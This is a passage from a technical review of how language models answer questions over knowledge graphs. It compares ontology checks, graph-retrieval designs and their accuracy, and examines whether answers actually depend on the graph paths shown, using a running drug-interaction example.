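Fixing mismatched identifiers does not always stop the check from flagging correct answers. On a private graph with nearly a billion triples, most of the data used different identifiers from the curated ontology, and the check flagged 56% to 73% of six models' correct answers. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms, the check flagged 70% to 85% of correct answers. Perhaps the matched terms brought more of the ontology's axioms into use.

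Publishers could find many of these problems before anyone relies on the check. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest comparing the ontology with a summary of the data before each release. Each flag also points to a readable axiom or a missing declaration that someone can correct.

### Errors that fit the ontology

The curated, data-derived and masked ontologies caught none of the 245 artificial changes of meaning. Suppose a doctor asks for the lowest dose of atorvastatin that triggers a warning, and the query returns the highest. The check would miss this error because the drug, the relation and the number all have the right types. One of the ontologies written with visible names caught 25.7% of these changes, but it also flagged 29.4% of correct queries.

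Real mistakes were often of this kind. The annotators also read 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged. They agreed that 21 followed the wrong path through the graph and that 13 used the wrong filter or scope. Even with a correct ontology, a structural test could have caught almost none of them.

A language model can look for such mistakes because it can compare the query with the question. The researchers had each model judge its own answers, given the question, the query and the results. The models caught 40.3% of their wrong answers and wrongly flagged 16.2% of their correct ones. In a separate test on artificial faults, model judges caught all 41 changes of meaning they were shown.

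But when the models retried the flagged answers with the judge's reason, they corrected 40 wrong answers and made 83 correct ones wrong. A judge also needs a model call for every answer. Its reason is generated text, whereas an ontology's flag comes from a test that a person can rerun.

### How a poor check can raise accuracy

When the models retried answers that the curated check had flagged, they corrected 28 wrong answers and changed five correct ones to wrong. The check flagged far more correct answers than wrong ones, but the models usually kept a correct answer when told to reconsider it. Accuracy can therefore rise even if the flags are hardly better than random.

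The message might not need to mention the ontology. A plain request to re-check corrected 20.2% of the flagged wrong answers, compared with 28.3% for a message naming the violated constraint, but it also turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones. There was no detectable overall difference in accuracy between the two messages. Allemang and Sequeda compared their repairs with a baseline that had no second attempt, so their gain includes any improvement GPT-4 would have made by simply trying again.

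Their setting was also more favorable to a check. GPT-4 wrote each query in one attempt without exploring the graph, and about half its first answers were wrong, so even random flags would have been correct about half the time. The graph was a view of a company database, mapped to the ontology, so it could contain few relations that the ontology didn't declare. On UniProt, the agents could run queries before answering, and most of their answers were already correct.

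In a test where agents had to return identifiers, Orzechowski and colleagues found that the Query Check's six pattern rules did somewhat better than random, flagging 34.8% of wrong answers and 22.1% of correct ones. With the two rules about readable names, which were a poor fit for this test, the check flagged about 90% of all answers.

Other reports also support checking. In *SAGA*, Zhang and Tsuda (2026) reran the Query Check with repairs on nine sets of questions about Wikidata and Freebase, another large public graph. This method scored higher than writing a query in one go on eight sets, but lower on all nine than SPINACH, an agent that explores the graph as it works.

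Their own system, SAGA, applies the ontology earlier by hiding relations that don't fit the type of thing the agent is considering. For example, a search for "Jackson" in a question about the US president returned the entry for the United States. SAGA hid the relation "conflict" because it didn't fit a country. The agent then searched again and found Andrew Jackson.

SAGA had the best F1 score (here, the overlap between returned and correct answers) on all nine sets. But its filter, which never removes a relation for lack of a declared domain, still removed 37.9% of the relations that the correct queries needed. On four of the sets, SAGA's average F1 was 48.6 with all of Wikidata's declared domain constraints and 46.1 with none, while SPINACH's was 36.7. So most of SAGA's advantage over SPINACH must have come from its other features, which include types sampled from the data.

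In *SPARQL-LLM*, Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2025) check queries against a schema taken from the data. Their system performed worse without this check, but they caution that it can't guarantee that a query has the right meaning. When Orzechowski and colleagues ran the same validator on the UniProt answers, it flagged 5.5% of the wrong ones and 6.5% of the correct ones.

Checks are more dependable for narrower jobs, such as preventing invented names. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, an agent looked up quality problems at a factory's bonding station under the identifier "BOND-1", but the real identifier was "S4". The search found nothing, so the agent reported that the station had no defects. Across 72 tool calls, restricting the agent to identifiers from the ontology cut invented ones from 43% to zero. The experiment measured only whether the identifiers were valid, and an agent can still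 choose the wrong valid one.

### What a pass means

A checker may let through an answer it couldn't test. In the UniProt study, the result was "unknown" if, for example, a value had no recorded type, and "not applicable" if no axiom covered the terms in the query. Neither result triggered a retry. An interface that displayed these results as passes would overstate what the checker had tested.

Passing every check shows only that a statement or query uses declared terms and that their types fit together. The false triple "azithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4" passes, although it contradicts the label it came from. A query for the drugs that CYP3A4 metabolises also passes, even if the doctor asked which drugs inhibit it.

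## Selecting parts of the graph for a language model

The public graph Freebase contains about 126 million triples. A language model can't read all of them for every question, so a system has to select a few. Readers can usually see the triples it selected but can't as easily find out what it left out.

Suppose a doctor asks, "Which antibiotics raise simvastatin levels?" Among many other triples, the graph contains these four:

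- CYP3A4 – metabolises – simvastatin
- clarithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4
- erythromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4
- itraconazole – inhibits – CYP3A4

The graph also lists clarithromycin and erythromycin as antibiotics and itraconazole as an antifungal, so the right answer is clarithromycin and erythromycin. Nobody has run the drug rule yet, so no triple states this directly.

### Translating the question into a query

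In the simplest design, a language model writes a formal query and a database runs it. The query for this question asks for every x that meets three conditions:

- x is an antibiotic
- x inhibits some e
- e metabolises simvastatin

The database returns both antibiotics and would return any others that matched, because it doesn't rank the results or stop at a fixed number. Anyone can read the query, run it again and list the triples behind each result. The translation from question to query is learned. Here the model translated "raise levels" as inhibiting an enzyme, so the query would miss an antibiotic that raised simvastatin levels in some other way. A pharmacist could notice this gap by reading the query.

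The drawback is that queries fail easily. In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that the queries models write often can't run, which leaves the user with no answer. A query can also fail because it depends on a relation the graph lacks. In *Think-on-Graph*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about Australia's majority party when the graph has no "majority party" relation.

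### Planning a path of relations

Reasoning on Graphs describes a system of the same name, which works in three steps. First, a language model proposes three relation paths, which are sequences of relations without any entities. A good path for the doctor's question follows "metabolises" and then "inhibits", both backwards. Second, an ordinary program starts at simvastatin and finds everything that path leads to, which is clarithromycin, erythromycin and itraconazole. Third, the model reads the results and writes the answer, ideally leaving out itraconazole, which is an antifungal.

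In symbols, the probability of an answer a to a question q, given a graph G, is

P(a | q, G) = Σ P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q),

where the sum runs over the relation paths z. The factor P(z | q) represents the planning, and the other factor represents the look-up and the reading. The same fine-tuned model, with 7 billion parameters, does both the planning and the reading.

Luo and colleagues trained the planner on the shortest paths between the entities in a question and its known answer. A shortest path isn't always relevant. If one company makes both simvastatin and clarithromycin, the path through the company is as short as the path through CYP3A4.

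The final reading step can lose correct answers that the program has already found. On Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), a set of questions that need several triples, the retrieved paths reached 67.9% of the correct answers, but the model's final answers included only 58.2%. However, 57.7% of the model's final answers were correct, compared with 18.9% of the answers the paths reached. A log can contain both lists, so a reader can see which answers the model dropped but not why.

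One published example uses a question about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, the US baseball championship. The program found two paths from the St. Louis Cardinals, one to Busch Stadium and one to Roger Dean Stadium, both through the same relation. The model chose Busch Stadium, the expected answer. Nothing in the paths favours either stadium, so the model probably relied on its parametric knowledge.

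### Letting the model walk the graph

Think-on-Graph has the language model choose every step. It uses beam search, which explores several paths at once and keeps only the best few after each step. Sun and colleagues keep three paths and allow three rounds. The doctor's question would go like this:

1. The model picks "simvastatin" as the starting point.
2. A program lists every relation attached to simvastatin. The model scores them and keeps three, perhaps "metabolises", "can cause" and "treats".
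3. The program finds the entities at the other end of these relations, and the model again keeps three, including CYP3A4.
4. The model judges whether it can answer yet. If not, steps 2 and 3 start again from the new entities.

In the second round, the search reaches the drugs that inhibit CYP3A4. If the graph lists 20 of them, the model discards at least 17. It might keep clarithromycin and two antifungals, and answer "clarithromycin". The answer and every triple it shows would be correct, but the doctor would not learn about erythromycin. A mistake in the first round would do more harm, because dropping "metabolises" would remove both antibiotics.

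A developer can log the discarded candidates and their scores, but can't tell from the log why erythromycin scored lower than an antifungal. The problem doesn't show up in the usual test score either, because a question counts as correct if the system's top answer is right, so naming one of the two antibiotics is enough.

Pruning has a large effect on accuracy. When the search kept only the single best path, accuracy on CWQ fell from 58.8% to 30.1%. Sun and colleagues then tried pruning with BM25, a standard formula that scores texts by the words they share, instead of the language model. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 51.4% on CWQ, and from 76.2% to 58.7% on WebQSP, a set of mostly simpler questions. Anyone can recompute a BM25 score, so these losses show roughly how much accuracy is lost by making the pruning inspectable. BM25 does worse because it relies on shared words, and the doctor's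 question has no word in common with "metabolises".

If three rounds don't find enough information, the model answers from its parametric knowledge alone. In an analysis of three test sets, roughly 20% of the correct answers were produced this way, and roughly another 7% combined the model's knowledge with the graph. In the Australian example, the graph supplies the prime minister's name and the model supplies the party. An interface that displayed only the path would make it look as if the graph supported the whole answer.

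The paths are still useful when the graph is wrong. When Think-on-Graph gave an outdated name for the Philadelphia Phillies' spring training stadium, a person could follow its path to the outdated triple and correct it.

Some pruning is unavoidable because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of search steps. If every entity has 30 links, a three-step search can produce 27,000 paths. In *Reliable Reasoning Path*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that supplying too many paths makes it harder for the model to find the right one. Their system therefore adds a learned module that ranks the paths and discards the weaker ones.

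An ontology can do some of this pruning. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Evidence Path Inference for Multi-hop Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, train a model to predict what type of thing the answer is. Their program then completes only paths whose last relation can lead to that type. They report accuracy on CWQ 8.9 points higher than the best earlier result. For the doctor's question, predicting "drug" would remove the paths to side effects and manufacturers, but wrongly predicting "enzyme" would remove every antibiotic. The predicted type is a single word, so a reader can check it.

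### Allowing only paths that exist

A language model that writes out a path may invent one. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, prevent this by restricting which words the model can generate. A program first collects every path of up to two steps from the entities in the question. It writes each path as a line of text and stores the lines in a prefix tree, an index of which tokens may follow any given beginning. As the model writes, the program multiplies its probability for each next token by

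C = 1 if the token continues a stored path, and C = 0 otherwise.

After "simvastatin – CYP3A4 –", the model can continue to clarithromycin but not to azithromycin, unless the graph contains the false triple about azithromycin.

A small fine-tuned model generates ten paths in this way, each with a suggested answer. A larger general model then reads them and writes the final answer, without constraints on its output.

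With the constraint, every path was in the graph. Removing it hardly changed accuracy on CWQ, but only 48.1% of the correct answers then came with a path that existed, so a correct answer is poor evidence that its path is real. In an example from WebQSP, the unconstrained system correctly answered that the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from Mobile, Alabama, but its path gave his birthplace as Tampa.

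Luo and colleagues call a path "faithful" if it exists in the graph. A path can meet this condition without having produced the answer or even supporting it. When someone asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, the constrained system followed a path from Ferguson to his child and then to another parent of that child. The answer was right, but the path doesn't show that the two are married, since people can have a child without being married.

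The constraint also doesn't prevent omissions. If there were 20 inhibitors of CYP3A4 and room for only ten paths, at least half of the drugs would be left out.

### Summarising clusters in advance

Some questions have no obvious starting point in the graph, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" Microsoft's GraphRAG prepares for them by summarising the graph before anyone asks. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, describe the process:

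1. A language model extracts entities and relationships from passages of text, and writes a short description of each.
2. The system merges entities that have the same name and summarises their descriptions.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely connected nodes, and divides those into smaller ones.
4. The model writes a summary of each community. If a large community has too much material, the summaries of its smaller parts replace some of the detail.
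5. When a question arrives, the model drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program discards the zeros and passes on the highest-rated drafts until the prompt is full. The model then writes the final answer.

A summary of the community around CYP3A4 might include the sentence "Several antibiotics, including clarithromycin, raise the levels of statins." This is a reasonable summary, but it omits erythromycin and doesn't distinguish simvastatin from atorvastatin, which has the 20 mg threshold. No single triple corresponds to the sentence. To check it, a pharmacist would have to trace it back to the descriptions, each of which may combine many passages, and then to the passages. Deleting a false triple wouldn't correct the sentence until the model rewrote the summary and any larger summaries that drew on it.

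The descriptions can also include claims that the source doesn't support. In Edge and colleagues' own example, the text says that Quantum Systems acquired NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip has recently gone public. The extracted description says that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until it went public. This is plausible, but Quantum Systems could have sold NeoChip before then.

When a small community doesn't fit into the prompt used to summarize it, the program adds the best-connected nodes first and stops when the prompt is full. Facts about a rarely mentioned antibiotic are therefore likely to be left out, and nothing in the summary will show that they are missing.

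### What each design can log

| Design | What the system can log | What a learned model decides without a checkable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Query translation | The query, every result and the matching triples | Which relations and conditions express the question |
| Reasoning on Graphs | The relation paths and everything they led to | Which relation paths to try, which results to leave out |
| Think-on-Graph | Entities visited, candidates, scores, triples kept | The scores, when to stop, when to use its own knowledge |
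| Graph-constrained decoding | The permitted paths and the ten generated | Which ten paths to generate, what to conclude from them |
| GraphRAG | Communities, summaries, partial answers, ratings | The wording of descriptions and summaries, the ratings |

None of these logs establishes whether the final model used the triples it received, which needs a separate test.

### Accuracy with and without a graph

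*KnowPath* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores the graph much as Think-on-Graph does, but first has the model write down what it already knows as triples and a path. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, answered 39.2% of the questions in CWQ correctly by itself and 73.5% when it used the system with Freebase.

Each part also worked well alone. Exploring the graph without the first step gave 67.3%, and writing triples from memory, with no graph, gave 64.7%. The graph added 28 points to a plain prompt, but only about 9 to a prompt that had the model write triples from memory. The memory-only version also beat Think-on-Graph, which scored 60.9% with the same model. Triples written from memory look just like triples from a graph, but they have no source that a reader could check.

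These tests also favour the graph. CWQ's questions were generated from Freebase queries, so Freebase normally contains the answers. When Sun and colleagues ran Think-on-Graph on Wikidata instead, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 54.9% on CWQ and from 76.2% to 68.6% on WebQSP. Without a graph, the model scored 37.6% and 62.0%, so switching graphs removed more than half of the gain on WebQSP. The expected answers can also be debatable. In the World Series example, ChatGPT without a graph named Sportsman's Park, where the Cardinals played in 1946, and the paper treats this as a hallucination.

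The designs differ greatly in cost. Luo and colleagues measured them on WebQSP, where a question counts as correct if any of the system's answers is right:

| Method | Correct | Seconds per question | Model calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search over graph paths | 79.0% | 1.8 | 1 | 330 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 85.7% | 2.6 | 2 | 521 |
| Think-on-Graph | 75.1% | 16.1 | 11.6 | 7,069 |
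| Graph-constrained decoding | 92.6% | 3.6 | 2 | 231 |

Think-on-Graph needs no training, whereas Reasoning on Graphs and graph-constrained decoding use models fine-tuned for the task. The fine-tuning accounts for some of the difference in accuracy. On the harder CWQ questions, Zhao and colleagues counted an average of 22.6 model calls for Think-on-Graph and 9.9 for KnowPath.

### Accuracy compared with text retrieval

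For most organisations, the realistic alternative to a graph is ordinary text retrieval, which gives the model the passages most similar to the question. *MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on five sets of questions. Two of the sets come from GraphRAG-Bench, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues built from medical guidelines and old novels (*When to use Graphs in RAG*, 2025). All the methods below used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The middle column shows results for 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several articles.

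| Method | Average accuracy | Linked facts (2WikiMultiHopQA) | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 31.0% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Text retrieval, five passages | 48.0% | 45.4% | 61.1% |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 41.4% | 38.6% | 55.7% |
| GFM-RAG | 55.3% | 61.1% | 58.2% |
| LinearRAG | 57.1% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| MemGraphRAG | 59.3% | 69.8% | 68.4% |

Of the 12 existing graph systems in the comparison, six scored lower on average than text retrieval. Results on the medical questions for GFM-RAG, which uses a neural network to select from the graph, illustrate one reason. It retrieved more of the necessary evidence than text retrieval did (84.3% against 71.8%), but its material was less relevant to the question (38.5% against 62.9%), and it gave fewer correct answers. Zhuang and colleagues found a similar loss of relevance in two other graph systems. In their example, a system answering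 a question about the effects of climate change might retrieve passages on economic policy because of a weak link in the graph.

Wu and colleagues blame the graphs, which are built by a model that reads each passage in isolation. In MemGraphRAG, extraction draws on a shared memory of earlier results. One agent looks for contradictions between triples, and another resolves them by comparing the source passages. The system also ignores triples whose pattern of types, such as "drug – inhibits – enzyme", is too rare in the collection. In a preliminary test, removing 40% of the triples this way raised accuracy from 64.9% to 65.3%. But average accuracy could easily rise even if the filter removed a rare drug interaction.

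Their results suggest that selection matters more than the quality of the graph. When they gave MemGraphRAG's graph to four other systems, the average scores rose by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. With the same graph, MemGraphRAG's own retrieval scored at least 2.7 points higher than any of the four. (The paper gives two figures for MemGraphRAG on the novels, 57.4% and 54.4%, and its average is consistent only with the lower one.)

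Microsoft's GraphRAG does poorly here partly because it was designed for broader questions. Edge and colleagues had a language model compare its answers to such questions with those from text retrieval, and the model judged GraphRAG's more comprehensive in 72% to 83% of comparisons. Text retrieval gave more direct answers, and the researchers did not score correctness. Most of GraphRAG's advantage seems to come from covering the whole collection. When the researchers summarised all the source text without a graph, the answers contained about as many distinct claims as GraphRAG's.

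GraphRAG's advantage over that method is that it uses fewer tokens. For a collection of podcast transcripts, the top-level summaries came to about 27,000 tokens per question, compared with about a million for the full text. But building the graph took 281 minutes, and text retrieval needed at most 8,000 tokens per question.

### Which questions benefit from a graph

Graph retrieval shows its clearest gains on questions that require linking facts from different documents. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, MemGraphRAG beat text retrieval by 24 points, compared with 7 on the medical guidelines. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, 2025) also found that each approach has strengths on different tasks. A graph may only add noise when a single passage states the fact. Xiang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a graph system was 13.4% less accurate than text retrieval on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.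 In another test they cite, graph retrieval took 2.3 times as long on average.

Training on graph paths may also help models with long chains of reasoning. In *Follow the Path*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025) fine-tuned models on reasoning that followed paths from Wikidata, and saw the largest gains on questions that needed three or more steps. However, they assumed that any question without recorded relations needed that many steps, so this group may include some questions that are just hard to classify.

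It's unclear how far these results apply to the strongest models of late 2026, which are much more capable than GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. One reason for caution is that, in the comparison by Loconte and colleagues, using a larger model improved results with text retrieval far more than results with their graph.

### Whether inspectability costs accuracy

The effect on accuracy depends on which step becomes inspectable. Replacing the language model with BM25 for pruning lowered Think-on-Graph's scores by 7 to 18 points. Restricting the model to paths that exist in the graph did not reduce accuracy on CWQ and improved it on WebQSP. Formal queries are the easiest design to check, but their results are mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, ChatKBQA, which is fine-tuned to write such queries, scored 76.5% on CWQ, ahead of KnowPath's 73.5%, but 78.1% on WebQSP, where KnowPath reached 89.0%.

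The most accurate systems in the comparison with text retrieval use the graph mainly as an index for finding passages. MemGraphRAG gives each node a starting weight according to how well it matches the question, then repeatedly spreads the weight along the links:

v⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = 0.5 · W v⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.5 · v⁽⁰⁾

Here v⁽⁰⁾ contains the starting weights and W describes the links. For the doctor's question, weight would flow from simvastatin to CYP3A4, then to the antibiotics and the passages that mention them. The model receives the five passages with the most weight and the top-ranked entities. Anyone with the graph and the starting weights can repeat this arithmetic, but a passage's rank may depend on thousands of links, so it has no short justification like {t1, t2, r}. The passages are easy to read, but if the one about erythromycin ranks sixth, the doctor won't see it. A correct formal query would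 have returned erythromycin and every other match.

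## Whether the answer depends on the path that is shown

Suppose a system answers the doctor's question about simvastatin with "clarithromycin" and displays the path simvastatin – CYP3A4 – clarithromycin. The path is in the graph, the answer is right, and the path supports it. But this interaction is well known, so a language model would probably name clarithromycin without a graph. The path may have been in the prompt and made no difference to the answer.

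A pharmacist who tried to correct the system by deleting "clarithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4" would discover whether the answer depends on the path. Clarithromycin would disappear from the answer if it does, but stay if the model answered from its parametric knowledge. A reasoner's proof doesn't have this problem, because its conclusion follows from the statements it lists.

Accuracy scores can hide the fact that an answer doesn't depend on the path shown. In *TRIAGE* (2026), which scores retrieval separately from answers, a model got 91.4% of questions right when the retrieved subgraph covered all the entities in the question, and 77.1% right when it covered fewer than half. *TRIAGE* attributes many of the correct answers in the second group to memory and calls them silent successes. This attribution is an inference, since a subgraph that misses most of the question's entities could still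 contain the answer.

Scores that compare wording, such as BLEU and ROUGE, have the same weakness. They count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. According to *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026), Ahmad and Khan (2026) found that such scores correlate only weakly with how well the graph supports an answer. When Ahmad and Khan removed graph retrieval, the scores held up even though the answers no longer had any traceable evidence.

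### Ways to test for dependence

Let q be the question, S the subgraph in the prompt, P the displayed path and a the answer. One measure of dependence is

Δ = Pr(a | q, S) − Pr(a | q, S without P).

If a model names clarithromycin in 98% of runs with the path and 96% without it, Δ is two percentage points. For a drug that exists only in a company's private graph, Δ might be close to 100. Researchers have several ways to look for such a difference:

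| Test | In the drug example | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the path | Delete the triples that link clarithromycin to simvastatin | The model may have used the path without needing it |
| Replace the subgraph | Supply triples about baseball instead | This removes evidence and adds a distraction |
| Change one triple | Replace "clarithromycin" with an invented name | The model may distrust the odd triple and use its memory |
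| Log the source | Record whether a query or the model produced the answer | The log doesn't show which triples the model used |

Removing the path shows whether the model needed it, which is slightly different from whether the model used it. A model that already knows about clarithromycin might still take its answer from the path when the path is there. For someone who wants to correct the system, it is more useful to know whether the model needs the path, because that determines whether a deletion will have any effect.

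An invented drug name gives the clearest positive result, because a model that answers with it must have read it in the prompt. A negative result is harder to interpret, since the model might have followed a more plausible triple.

### Replacing the subgraph

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) reports the most direct of these tests. The study used 125 questions about Wikidata and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. Each question came with a formal query known to be correct, which identified the answer path (the triples needed to reach the answer). The standard prompt contained 50 triples, including this path and other facts about nearby entities. F1 here measures word overlap with the correct answers.

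In one experiment, on four of the six models, Canedo kept the path and replaced all the other triples with triples from an unrelated question. F1 changed by +0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031. Models that could already answer the questions might be unaffected by what else was in the prompt, so Canedo also looked at the 48 questions that the models could not answer unaided. On those, F1 changed by +0.015, which was also too small to distinguish from chance.

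The path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average. An interface that displayed the whole prompt as "evidence" would therefore show about 27 triples that had no measurable effect on accuracy. Some of them may still have affected individual answers, since gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

Removing the path had a large effect. Canedo replaced the whole subgraph with one from another question, under two prompts. The permissive prompt allowed the models to combine the supplied facts with their own knowledge, and the strict prompt allowed only the supplied facts.

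| Facts in the prompt | F1, own knowledge allowed | F1, supplied facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| Unrelated subgraph | 0.231 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.299 (different prompt) | 0.035 |

With the permissive prompt, models kept more than a third of their score even when the supplied facts were irrelevant to the question. These correct answers came almost entirely from memory. F1 was 0.551 on questions a model could already answer without a graph, and 0.006 on questions it couldn't. A system that displayed the supplied triples beside these answers would show users correct answers with irrelevant evidence.

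The strict prompt made the models depend on the graph much more. Without the right facts they gave hardly any correct answers, and Canedo interprets the low score as models declining to answer. A pharmacist who corrects triples would want this behavior. But Canedo tested only complete paths and unrelated subgraphs. If one of a path's three triples is missing, the model might fill the gap from memory without mentioning it, even under the strict prompt. A single false triple among true ones is also harder to notice than 50 triples on the wrong subject.

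### What Canedo could not measure

Most of the fall from 0.627 to 0.231 comes from losing the correct facts, so it doesn't measure how strongly a wrong graph overrides a model's prior knowledge. A better comparison is between an unrelated subgraph and no facts, where the difference was only −0.068. Even that figure is unreliable, because the prompt without facts asked the models to answer to the best of their knowledge, so the wording changed along with the facts. The effect also varied by model. GPT-5 scored higher with an unrelated subgraph (0.387) than with none (0.334), whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027.

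A similar mismatch produced a false finding in Canedo's earlier analysis, which compared models that had the graph and the strict prompt with models that had neither. The graph seemed to lower F1 by 0.082 on questions that needed three relations and by 0.338 on those that needed four. When Canedo gave both groups the strict prompt, the graph raised F1 by 0.268 and 0.147 respectively, though the gain on four-relation questions was based on only 12 questions and could be due to chance. Canedo retracted the original comparison but doesn't conclude that a graph can never do harm. On the same 12 four-relation questions, models that were free to use their own knowledge scored 0.545 without a graph and 0.425 with one, though those prompts didn't match either.

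Canedo reports that it is unknown how the strict instruction affects F1 when the graph is right. At first the instruction seemed to lower F1 by 0.045. However, the strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, which the scoring program could read more reliably than free text. When Canedo switched off the program's fallback for free text, the strict prompt scored 0.039 higher. Both results were statistically significant, so more data would not settle the matter.

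The questions also limit the findings because they concern public facts that the models had probably seen in training. Models would be less able to answer from memory if the questions drew on a hospital's private graph. Some subgraphs also lacked the answer. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the subgraph contained triples about the explorer Alexander von Humboldt and the racing driver Jenson Button. The study also had no retriever, and real systems may lose parts of a path in ways that these experiments didn't imitate.

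### Logging where the answer came from

A system can also reduce the number of steps at which the language model can rely on its memory. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for American directors who have worked with winners of the Oscar for best actor. A system like Think-on-Graph might keep three of the 97 winners and find the directors they worked with. The language model would then decide from memory which directors are American, and might include Tom Hooper, who is British.

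In Liu and colleagues' system, the model chooses only relations, and a database does the rest. A *main chain* leads from the award to its winners and then to directors. A *constraint chain* leads from the directors to their nationalities. The database runs both chains as one query and returns

E_final = E_cand ∩ E_con,

where E_cand contains the candidates from the main chain and E_con those that satisfy the constraint. For the doctor's question, the main chain would find clarithromycin, erythromycin and itraconazole, and a constraint chain about drug classes would remove itraconazole, the antifungal. No step requires the model to remember what kind of drug itraconazole is.

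Sometimes the model can't find a suitable chain. If only the constraint chain fails, the model filters the candidates using its own knowledge. If the main chain fails, the model answers the question without the graph. The system logs which of these happened, and the Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR) turns the log into a score:

KGR = (1/N) Σ w(aᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, and w(aᵢ) is the weight for question i. The weight is 1 if the graph query produced the answer, 0.5 if the model had to complete partial results from the graph, and 0 if the model answered alone. Liu and colleagues applied the same categories to Think-on-Graph and to Plan-on-Graph, a related system that plans its route and corrects itself. These are the results with GPT-4.1-mini, as percentages:

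| System | KGR, WebQSP | KGR, CWQ | F1, CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no graph | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.2 |
| Think-on-Graph | 56.5 | 30.3 | 41.2 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 63.3 | 37.1 | 42.2 |
| Liu and colleagues' system | 90.4 | 69.1 | 57.8 |

On CWQ, Think-on-Graph's answers were only six points better than those from a model with no graph, perhaps because its KGR was low. Liu and colleagues' system had both the highest KGR and the highest F1, so computing the last step doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy.

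The KGR counts an answer fully if queries produced it and as half if the model completed partial results, so it is not the share of answers that came from the graph. A score of 69.1 could mean that queries produced 69.1% of the answers and the model produced the rest alone, or that queries produced 38.2% and the model completed partial results for all the others. The weight of 0.5 is a convention, and nobody measured how much the completed answers depended on the graph.

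Liu and colleagues also multiply KGR by F1 to get a combined score, Faithful-F1. Suppose a system answers half its questions correctly and takes half its answers from the graph. Its Faithful-F1 is 25% whether the correct answers are the ones from the graph or the ones from memory. Multiplying the two scores for each question and then averaging would distinguish these cases.

### Whether a log measures dependence

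When a query produced the answer, the log is good evidence that the answer depends on the path shown. The database returned clarithromycin because certain triples matched, and the same query would no longer return it if someone deleted the only triple linking it to CYP3A4. The model still chooses which relations to query, and its memory may influence that choice.

When the model completed an answer, the log shows only which candidates it received. If the model got the three drugs and returned the two antibiotics, it must have supplied the drug classes itself. It may also have known both antibiotics already and ignored the list. To find out, someone would have to change the list and rerun the model, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

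Even where a query produced the answer, rerunning the whole system after a correction can return the same answer from a different source. Suppose a pharmacist deletes every triple about inhibitors of CYP3A4. The main chain no longer yields an answer, so the system falls back on the model, which names clarithromycin again, this time from memory. Only the log shows that the source has changed. An interface for corrections would therefore need to display the log entry along with the answer, or switch the fallback off.

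In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the question asks which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. The main chain found eight teams, and the constraint chain used the song to select Washington Huskies football, with six model calls in all. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph each made about 30 calls, stopped using the graph and answered "University of Washington", which didn't match the expected answer. Without the constraint chain, Liu and colleagues' system dropped from 69.1 to 49.8 in KGR on CWQ and from 57.8 to 52.0 in F1. Part of the KGR drop is due to how the metric is defined, because an answer that the model filters can score at most 0.5.

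### Labels and citations that the model writes

In Liu and colleagues' system, an ordinary program keeps the log. In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model to label each reasoning step as taken from the graph or inferred from its own knowledge. To test the labels, they removed them from the answers to 300 questions and had a stronger language model judge whether the supplied paths supported each claim.

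| Label | Claims | Supported by the supplied paths |
|---|---|---|
| From the graph | 1,745 | 81.0% |
| Inferred | 814 | 26.0% |

The labels are informative, but nearly one in five claims labelled as coming from the graph had no support in the paths. The sample included only answers that used both labels, so the rates for other answers may differ.

A path can also support a claim that doesn't depend on it. If the path states that clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, that claim counts as supported even if the model would have written it anyway. The training method makes this a concern. A larger model wrote the example explanations after seeing the correct answers, so the small model learned from reasoning that had been steered to a known conclusion. On CWQ, the trained model got 56.5% of questions right with no paths and 65.6% with paths from the graph, so many of its correct answers probably didn't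 need the graph.

The labels did not make the answers more accurate. A version trained without them scored slightly higher when it used paths from the graph, with 68.1% on CWQ and 88.1% on WebQSP, compared with 65.6% and 87.1% for the version trained with them. The value of the labels therefore depends on whether readers can rely on them.

Canedo's models had to cite the triples they used, and a program checked whether each cited triple matched one in the prompt. About 85% did. When Canedo required the evidence before the answer, this share rose by about three percentage points, but answer F1 fell by 0.021. When Canedo filled the prompt with unrelated triples around the path, accuracy held steady, but the share of matching citations fell from 91.4% to 88.8%. Canedo suggests that the models cited irrelevant triples more often. But the study counts even an irrelevant triple as a match if it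 was in the prompt, so the extra mismatches may have been triples that the models invented or misquoted.
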